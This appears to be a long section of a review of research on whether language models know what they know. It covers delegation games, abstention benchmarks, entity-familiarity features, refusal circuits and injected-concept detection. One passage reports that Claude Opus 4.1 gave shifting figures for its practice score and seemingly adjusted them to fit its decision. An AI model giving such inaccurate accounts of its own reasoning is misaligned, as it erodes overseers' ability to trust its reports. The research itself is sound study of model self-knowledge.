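*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) measured confidence through models' behavior rather than their self-reports. Assistants are trained on so much introspective writing that a convincing self-report proves little. The design borrows from experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure.

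Each model first takes an ordinary test to establish which questions it gets right. The game prompt then presents a record of 50 other questions, with the model's own answers and whether an invented teammate got each one right. The model then either answers a new question or writes "T" to pass it to the teammate. Its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

The ideal threshold is the teammate's success rate. If the teammate got 20 of the 50 right, the model should estimate its own chance of success, answer if that is above 40%, and delegate otherwise.

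Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models answered 447 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 500 open-ended factual questions from SimpleQA. Ackerman also made a version of each set in the other format, to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the format.

A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that merely look hard. The analysis therefore controlled for each question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, as well as answer type on SimpleQA and human difficulty ratings on GPQA. For models that reveal token probabilities, it also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

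After these controls, many models were still more likely to answer the questions they had got right in the ordinary test, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

The models could not have reached a correlation of 1, though, because the probability a model gave its top answer predicted whether that answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, and its confidence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.75, the best possible choices about whether to answer, based on that confidence, would have a correlation of only about 0.37 with correctness.

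Ackerman's second measure depends less on the quality of the signal. It correlates the choice to answer or delegate with the entropy of the model's answer probabilities in the ordinary test. The correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. It would be about 0.8 for a model that delegated whenever entropy exceeded a fixed cut-off, if entropy had a bell-shaped distribution and the cut-off split the questions in half. Even the best model's choices therefore depended on much besides its uncertainty, and the weak link with correctness seems to come partly from a poor signal and partly from poor use of it.

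### Facts and reasoning

People can often tell at once whether they know a fact, but find it harder to tell whether they could solve a problem. Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions on either measure.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on 11 models, found that whether models saw answer options mattered more than the subject of the questions. Its first results had seemed to show the reverse of the human pattern. Eight models were more accurate in the game than in the ordinary test on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, but only two were on SimpleQA's open-ended factual questions. When the formats were swapped, several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded with four options to choose from, and many did worse on the science questions without options.

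Much of the remaining failure came from poor thresholds for answering and from unstable answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered too often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too often. DeepSeek's model too often gave wrong answers in the game to questions it had answered correctly in the ordinary test. Most models' choices correlated significantly with their earlier results on all four sets. The highest correlation was 0.32 before any controls.

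This correlation depends somewhat on the threshold, although the interim report treats it as unaffected. In the invented example above, it is 0.69 at a threshold of 50% and 0.62 at 80%, and it can't be measured for a model that answers everything.

### Other ways to win the game

In the standard game, the model writes either its answer or "T" in the same place in the output. If it gives option B a probability of 90%, little is left for "T", so it will answer without having assessed its confidence. To rule this out, Ackerman ran a version in which the model first writes only whether it will answer. Models still generally succeeded in this version, but the effect was smaller.

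Ackerman also warns that post-training may have taught some models which kinds of question they are good or bad at. A model could then delegate by category, using a learned fact about itself rather than a signal about the specific question. Ackerman doubts that this fully explains the results, because models from several companies succeeded, even on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have prepared them for.

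The controls also leave out other models' results on the same questions, so the choices could still reflect which questions are hard for any language model. Only a test with a second model, like those in the previous section, could rule that out.

A companion test, the Second Chance Game, checks whether a model can predict what it would have answered. The model is given a question from the ordinary test with its old answer hidden, is told that the answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. In a control version, it is told only that the answer was lost in transmission. Several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the increase was at best about half of what perfect self-prediction would produce. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an increase on both multiple-choice sets that random choices, implausible choices or added noise couldn't explain.

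This is some evidence that these models can predict their own answers without the fine-tuning that Binder and colleagues' models had needed. But these models were more likely to change an answer when they had been unsure of it the first time. If a model could predict its own answer, it should change that answer most reliably when the answer is most predictable.

### Why statements and choices diverge

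Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were of getting each question right, offering eight ranges from below 5% to above 90%. Their stated confidence generally followed surface features of the question more closely than their choices in the game did, and followed the entropy of their answers less closely.

This is likely because training text contains many examples of people saying how sure they are, but far fewer of someone writing "T" to pass a question to a teammate. Even in the game, though, surface features often predicted choices as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Models sometimes responded to these features in the wrong direction. For example, several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

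Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even when the teammate's record was perfect. OpenAI's four models were significantly biased towards answering in 15 of 16 combinations of model, subject and format. Ackerman suggests that a "personality" from RLHF may be responsible, which is plausible but hard to confirm without the base models. Grading that penalizes "I don't know", described earlier, would also encourage models to answer.

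Grok 3 made the opposite error. In one game, it passed a question about the video game *Terraria* to a teammate that had answered only 5 of 50 questions correctly, and wrote that it had little confidence in the teammate. It added that it would have answered 16 May 2011, the same date it had given in the ordinary test, where the tokens in its answer had an average probability of 0.74. That average isn't the probability that the answer was correct, but it's hard to see why Grok 3 chose the teammate over its own answer.

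Models' explanations for their choices were sometimes useless. Claude Opus 4.1 put its score on the 50 practice questions at 22%, 64% and 36% at different times, and Ackerman notes that it seemed to adjust the figure to fit its decision.

The signal may also have shifted between the ordinary test and the game. When models chose to answer in the game, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time. A model that changed its answer may have been unsure in one context and fairly sure in the other, so a reasonable choice in the game could look wrong when judged by the earlier result.

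Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the signal well enough for its team to beat the better of two fixed strategies, always answering and always delegating. The margin was 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

### Nineteen models and one sense of difficulty

Thresholds also explain much of how assistants differ when they state their confidence before answering. *LLM Metacognition*, published by the data company Pareto AI, compared 19 frontier models on SQuAD questions. SQuAD normally supplies a passage containing the answer, but the researchers removed it, so the models had to rely on memory. They asked each model, "do you think you can answer this correctly?", and let it reason before it replied yes or no.

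The models' replies predicted their own results fairly well, but across models, average confidence had almost no relationship to average accuracy. The fitted line had a slope of 0.097, where 1 would mean that the two rose by equal amounts. With 19 models, the researchers couldn't distinguish this slope from zero.

Pareto AI then treated each yes or no as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cut-off, and estimated how much of the variation in those scores the models shared. One shared factor, which the researchers interpret as a sense of how hard each question is, explained 55% of the variation, and a second explained 30%. They dismiss the second as an artefact of models that say yes or no to nearly everything, and tested this by shuffling the questions separately for each model. The size of the artefact is unclear, because they report in the text that shuffling produced a second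 factor of about 25%, but a figure caption gives about 2% for the largest factor.

They also tried to reproduce each model's replies by moving a single threshold. In a twentieth model, Mistral 7B, they measured the average difference between its internal states when it said yes and when it said no. Adding more or less of that difference to its state made it more or less likely to say yes. With the best setting for each of the 19 models, Mistral's replies agreed with that model's about 80% of the time. This fits the idea that the models share a scale but have different thresholds, but the 80% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model says yes to 80% of questions, another model can match it 80% of the time by always saying yes.

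The later paper by Moran and Whiting, whose results on paired models the previous section described, extended the comparison to 20 models and six benchmarks. It also found that a model's readiness to say yes partly carries over from one benchmark to another, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. The threshold for saying yes therefore seems to be partly a general tendency of the model, separate from its knowledge of a given subject.

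On the SQuAD questions, the shared sense of difficulty correlated at 0.59 with how hard the questions actually were for the models. The correlation was only 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models gave the same reply or got the same result.

Moran and Whiting also asked selected models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a finer measure of confidence. They compared this share with the average yes-or-no reply of all the models, and with a simple classifier that used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as how often it wrote "maybe" or "wait". Each cell gives the AUROC for predicting whether the model in that row would answer correctly.

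| Benchmark | Model | Its own replies | All models' replies | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, no passages | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
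| SQuAD, no passages | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average of all the models' replies beat the model's own in every row except MMLU-Pro, where they were about equal. An operator could therefore often learn more about whether Claude 3 Haiku would succeed by asking many models than by asking Haiku repeatedly. This doesn't show that the models lacked private knowledge, because averaging many opinions cancels errors and would help even if they had it.

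The classifier beat the model's own replies in four of the seven rows. In those cases, the question and the reasoning contained useful evidence missing from the final yes or no. But the classifier had the advantage of training on which answers were right, and on LegalBench it reached 0.662 from the question alone.

### How often current models decline to answer

The main public figures on abstention come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models can't search for answers. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

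The last two columns of the invented table show the net score and the hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partially.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score, 4.8, because its accuracy was almost as high, at 36%, and it declined to answer more often.

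Scores have risen substantially since then. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses a harder selection of the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. This means it answers about 12% of questions wrongly and declines or partially answers about 9%, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

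Neither Gemini model is in the top three on net score, where third place has 64. Because their hallucination rate is 4%, their accuracy can be at most about 66%, so they must decline or only partially answer at least about a third of the questions. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but also gives more wrong answers.

We can't tell from these figures whether Gemini 4 has a better signal or only a higher threshold, because the model gave no answers to grade on the questions it declined. A second run in which the models had to answer everything would show how many of the declined questions they could have got right. Ackerman's ordinary test serves this purpose in the Delegate Game.

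A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third on the current leaderboard with a rate of 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B, which is even smaller, led an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis with 1%.

GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the current top three on any of these measures. On the earlier leaderboard, its predecessor GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (67%). Fable 5.1 must have answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly, and GPT-6 Astra no more than about 21%.

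Accuracy measures a model's knowledge of the world and doesn't involve confidence. The hallucination rate and the net score depend on whether the model declines when it would be wrong, which is closer to testing whether it knows what it knows. But a model that reasons first can instead draft an answer and judge whether it is correct, which is a question about the world, and the scores don't distinguish between these two ways of deciding. None of these figures measures calibration, since the models don't state a probability.

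Sometimes more than one model decides whether to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 9% of the benchmark's questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its score, a record at the time, reflects both models. The leading Fable 5.2 entries also list a fallback.

Developers can raise a model's net score and its hallucination rate together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. If Opus 4.8's accuracy was between 30% and 60%, these changes imply that accuracy rose by about 8 to 11 points. Some of that gain may come from new knowledge, and some from correct guesses on questions that Opus 4.8 would have declined to answer.

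## Evidence from inside the network

A model that declines a question about an obscure basketball player may have failed to retrieve the fact, or it may only have failed to recognize the name. Its output doesn't show which happened. Researchers with access to the network's hidden states can look for the information the model uses to decide whether to answer, change it, and see whether the decision changes.

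### Directions, features and steering

Each hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, is a list of 2,048 numbers, or a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in this space, and a state's position along a direction shows how strongly the property is present. For example, in two dimensions, a state at (2, 1) has a position of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

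Finding a direction with a linear probe requires labelled examples, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates every hidden state x as a sum of just a few of them:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

Here b is a constant, the d's are the directions, and the a's, called activations, are mostly zero. Training penalizes the approximation error and the number of non-zero activations. One autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B has 32,768 directions and uses 50 of them for each state. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a feature. They infer what a feature represents from the passages where it is active, so its label is an interpretation.

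Steering adds a multiple α of a direction d to the hidden state x while the model runs, so x becomes x + αd. With d = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the state (2, 1) moves to (5, 5), and its position along d rises from 2 to 7. If steering changes the output in the expected way, the direction can influence what the model does. A successful probe doesn't show this, because it can find information that the network never uses. A large change to the hidden state may also disrupt the network in general, so researchers compare it with equally large changes in random directions.

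### Known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to study how Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the base models fill in facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

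They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name. For every feature, they took the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown ones. Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, and those that best separated the groups were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both separated known from unknown entities for all four kinds of entity. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown entities were active more often and those for known entities less often, as expected.

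The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base model, but they also affected the chat model. The researchers asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined to answer. Steering with the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all 100. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers instead altered the weights so that no layer could write along that direction. Steering could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, or invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

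Pretraining rewards a base model for tracking which names it recognizes, because it should concentrate its probability on one answer, such as a particular birthday, only when it has learned the fact. Gemma 2's developers later included training examples that encourage refusals instead of invented answers. The network could probably learn when to refuse most easily by connecting refusals to a signal it already had, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this happened.

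The experiment leaves part of this account unproved. The refusal tests used only the chat model, so they don't show that the connection was missing before post-training. The pushes were large, about twice the typical size of the hidden state. The experiment also left out partly known entities, the cases where a model most needs to judge what it knows. The researchers didn't check whether the names could be sorted equally well using another model's record, so the features may partly track how famous a name is.

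The researchers also asked the model directly about each entity, with questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" The model favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted this preference only slightly. So the network can contain a fairly good signal that a name is unfamiliar, and that signal can strongly affect the model's refusals but have little effect on its answers to direct questions about whether it knows the name.

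The signal also affects retrieval. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and in the smaller Gemma, heads in layers 18 and 20 copy facts about an entity to the place where the answer will appear. Steering with the unknown-entity direction made such heads attend less to the entity's name. The most useful entity features appear around layer 9, well before this copying, so they can't indicate whether it succeeded. At most, they could reflect how much information about the entity the earlier layers have already gathered.

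The researchers looked for a more specific signal in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, using only questions it had tried to answer. One feature, measured just before the answer began, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases such as "under investigation" and "not disclosed", where the information is missing for everyone. A network trained on people's writing may therefore use a general concept of missing information to represent its own uncertainty.

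### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed assistant. By tracing how features affect one another on individual prompts, the researchers found a circuit that is on by default and leads the model to say it lacks the information to answer. When a question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this response and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate those features strongly enough, so the model declines to say which sport he plays.

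When the researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" features, the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

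The default refusal seems to be part of the Assistant character. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features. When the researchers removed the conversation format and gave the model only "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". They say the model was operating as a base model, and that guessing a sport is reasonable for a system trained to complete text. But the network had already been post-trained, so the example shows the effect of the conversation format, not what the base checkpoint contained.

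The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The features for known entities and known answers were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they partly suppressed the refusal. Inhibiting those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

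### Familiarity without the fact

The error about Karpathy shows why a model may correctly say "I don't know" without inspecting its knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the mechanism for recognizing an entity appears to be separate from those that retrieve facts about it. A model can therefore answer questions about its knowledge with a circuit that predicts what it is likely to know, without examining what it has retrieved. Similarly, someone who has heard of an author might assume they can name one of the author's books before trying to think of a title.

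Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it meets four requirements. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That influence must occur inside the network, since a model's earlier answers give it no information that an outsider couldn't also get by reading them. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it. A familiarity signal can meet all four requirements for a report such as "I recognize this name". For "I know where this person was born", it doesn't meet the requirement of causal dependence unless the report also depends on whether the network has that fact.

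Familiarity and output consistency often rise and fall together, but they come apart in some cases.

| Question about | Familiarity | Output consistency | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous person, with the fact learned | High | High | Right |
| An unknown person | Low | Usually low | Usually wrong |
| A famous person, with the fact missing | High | Usually low | Usually wrong |
| A famous person, with a wrong association learned | High | High | Wrong |

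Access depends on how the model produces its report, so the table has no column for it. A model that correctly predicts that its answers will vary may have learned that questions about minor officials are hard, or its report may draw on the actual spread of its possible answers. Only the second would be access. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the report changes accordingly.

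Ferrando and colleagues compared entities like those in the first two rows, where familiarity, consistency and accuracy all differ, so the features they found could reflect any of the three. The question about Karpathy belongs in the third row, where the model's decision to answer followed familiarity, though a single example can't show how common this is.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied errors about familiar subjects on a larger scale. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did. An example is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city he has strong links to. Other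 errors were unassociated, such as giving "Portland" as the birthplace of a person the model has no information about.

For Llama, existing detection methods separated unassociated errors from right answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. The researchers also tried to train the model to refuse questions it would get wrong while still answering those it would get right. It then refused 82% of questions that produced unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that produced associated ones. Hidden states therefore seem to reflect mainly whether the model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, rather than whether its answer is correct.

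Some of this difference comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed the wrong answers that depended most on the subject as associated errors. Right answers also depend on the subject, so any detector that uses this dependence will do badly on associated errors. They acknowledge this problem for their attention results and point out that two other kinds of intervention gave the same pattern. Associated errors were 16% of Llama's errors (1,406 of 8,787). But for the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, they were nearly three in ten errors, making up 14% of all answers compared with 34% for unassociated errors. People probably ask about these subjects most often.

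### What a refusal direction controls

Not every model refuses by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to three post-trained models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Some questions were about well-known facts, some were about obscure ones, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, and the rest were about events after the models' training data ended.

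Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 questions, all from this last group. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions, though it got 102 of them wrong. Nearly all its refusals opened with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and nearly all the later questions mentioned a year. The model therefore seems to refuse because of the date in the question, not because it has detected that it lacks the fact. Its default is to answer. Llama 3.2 3B refused 475 of the 487 later questions that it failed to answer correctly, which is closer to the pattern in Claude. Kazei suggests that whether a model answers or refuses by default depends on post-training.

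A probe on Qwen's hidden state before the first token of its reply could distinguish upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question, and for Gemma 2 2B the margin was 16.3 points. When predicting whether Qwen's answer would be right, the probe's advantage was no more than about 3 points, which is within the noise. The final layers must contain information about how the reply will begin because the first token is computed from them, but they don't have to contain information about whether the answer is right.

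Kazei then steered Qwen along the refusal direction. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, a push slightly smaller than the hidden state made 97% of the replies open with words typical of a refusal. Only 30% were actual refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Writing the opening words for the model produced about the same share of refusals. Pushing the opposite way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of right answers intact. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins but does not supply or remove the fact needed to answer.

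A single sparse autoencoder feature that raises the probability of the word "as" was enough to produce the refusal openings. This autoencoder was also trained on a base model, so a direction's transfer from a base model to its post-trained version doesn't by itself show that the direction represents knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues have better evidence because they chose directions for separating known entities from unknown ones and only then tested how those directions affect refusals.

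Llama 3.2 3B had a much clearer signal of whether it would be right. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the probe beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. Llama's margin was still 20.8 points when Kazei left out refusals. Llama 3's developers had generated refusals for questions the model answered confidently but wrongly, while the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This step may have strengthened Llama's signal, because it gives the model evidence about its own errors. But Kazei didn't test the base versions, and the models also differ in their pretraining.

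### Uncertainty about the answer

The probabilities a model gives to its answers are a more specific signal than recognition of a name. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tests whether Llama 3.1 8B already contains structure that supports weak judgements of its own uncertainty, and whether later training connects that structure to the model's reports and decisions. In one task, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with the uncertainty in its probabilities when it answers the same multiple-choice question separately. In the other, a version of the Delegate Game, the model either answers or defers.

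The hypothesis makes four predictions. Stated confidence should track answer uncertainty somewhat before any training on the task. Training on one task should help with the other. After training, a linear probe should be able to read more information about answer uncertainty from the hidden states the model uses to report its confidence. Finally, intervening on the relevant directions should change the reported confidence.

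The pretrained model's confidence tracked its uncertainty about the answer better than chance, and instruction tuning followed by fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter improved this match. Training on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence, although the training labels recorded only whether to answer or defer. Directions inside the network for stated confidence aligned with those for certainty about the answer, and intervening on these directions changed the confidence the model reported while mostly preserving its accuracy.

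This result can be reconciled with the earlier finding that percentages from the base version of the same model were useless for predicting its success on factual questions, because the two tests measured different things. The earlier test used open-ended questions and scored the percentages against right and wrong answers. The ICML study uses multiple-choice questions and scores confidence against the spread of the model's own probabilities, which can be narrow even when the answer is wrong. Its result fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts that a calibrated base model has an estimate of its own answers before it writes them.

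A correlation between an internal direction and the model's reported confidence could arise just because both vary with question difficulty. Interventions address this, because if changing the direction changes the report, the report depends on something inside the network. The direction might still only control the writing of confident words, like Qwen's direction for opening a refusal, but its alignment with answer certainty makes this less likely. A stricter test would change how widely the model's answers are spread and check that its stated confidence changes by the right amount.

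*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* reports a similar result for a larger, post-trained model. Directions associated with uncertainty in multiple-choice answers carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence and to delegation. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated, while removing them had weaker and more selective effects. The model can therefore use this information to decide whether to delegate, but it seems able to make that decision in other ways too.

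Post-training can also change the uncertainty that a good report must describe. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined the first token of short answers from base and post-trained Qwen and Llama models. They looked at errors in which the model gave at least 20% probability to tokens that could begin the right answer, but chose a token that could not. In the post-trained Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed at about 0.30. A large base model's probabilities would therefore indicate more uncertainty about such an answer than those of the assistant built from it.

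Yeom and colleagues also argue that large models often have the right answer available when they give a wrong one. In 780 of the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B's errors (47%), the model gave at least 20% probability to a first token of the right answer. However, in 610 of these cases, it wrote a correct first token and then went wrong, as when it gives "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". "Adam" begins both names, so its probability is weak evidence that the model knew the right one. The 170 cases where the model chose a different first token are better evidence, and they make up 10% of its errors.

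### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey tested for access more directly by adding the direction for a concept, such as "bread", to the model's hidden state. Lindsey then told the model that a thought might have been injected and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Adding the direction for "bread" makes the model more likely to say the word, so it isn't surprising that the model can name the concept. Its ability to detect the injection is more interesting, because it has to answer "yes" only when its hidden state has been altered, and nothing in the text reveals whether it has.

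*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on this task. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so it couldn't tell the two apart. The post-trained version made no false claims and detected 10.8% of the injections at a moderate strength. The researchers also tested OLMo 3.1 32B after different stages of training and further trained some copies themselves. The table shows the rate of correct claims minus the rate of false ones, so zero means no ability to detect injections.

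| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Correct minus false detections, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Developers' model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Developers' model after DPO | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, with the researchers' own DPO | +14.4 |
| Fine-tuned model, with more supervised training on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| Base model, with DPO only | +8.4 |

The ability appeared when training contrasted preferred responses with rejected ones, but not when the model only learned to imitate the preferred responses. The training data didn't have to cover any particular subject. The researchers don't know why the contrast matters. Since DPO also badly damaged calibration in the Mistral comparison, the same kind of training may weaken one source of self-knowledge while adding another.

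The circuit in the post-trained Gemma resembles the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features produce "no" by default, and an injected concept activates many others that suppress them. According to the paper's summary, base models lack this circuit, but the most important "no" feature did respond to injections in the base model, though much more weakly. Post-training seems to have built much of this mechanism, whereas in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments it probably used a signal that was already there.

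Post-trained models can also detect more than they normally report. Removing the direction responsible for refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its rate of false claims from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single constant vector and adding it to the hidden state throughout raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false claims.

These experiments provide the best evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but researchers created that state, and it never occurs in normal use. Noticing that a state is unusual for its context also differs from judging whether the network has stored a fact. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* leaves open whether the same circuits are involved in other kinds of self-report. A closer test would erase a single fact about a famous person, leaving the name familiar, and check whether the model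 stopped claiming to know that fact.
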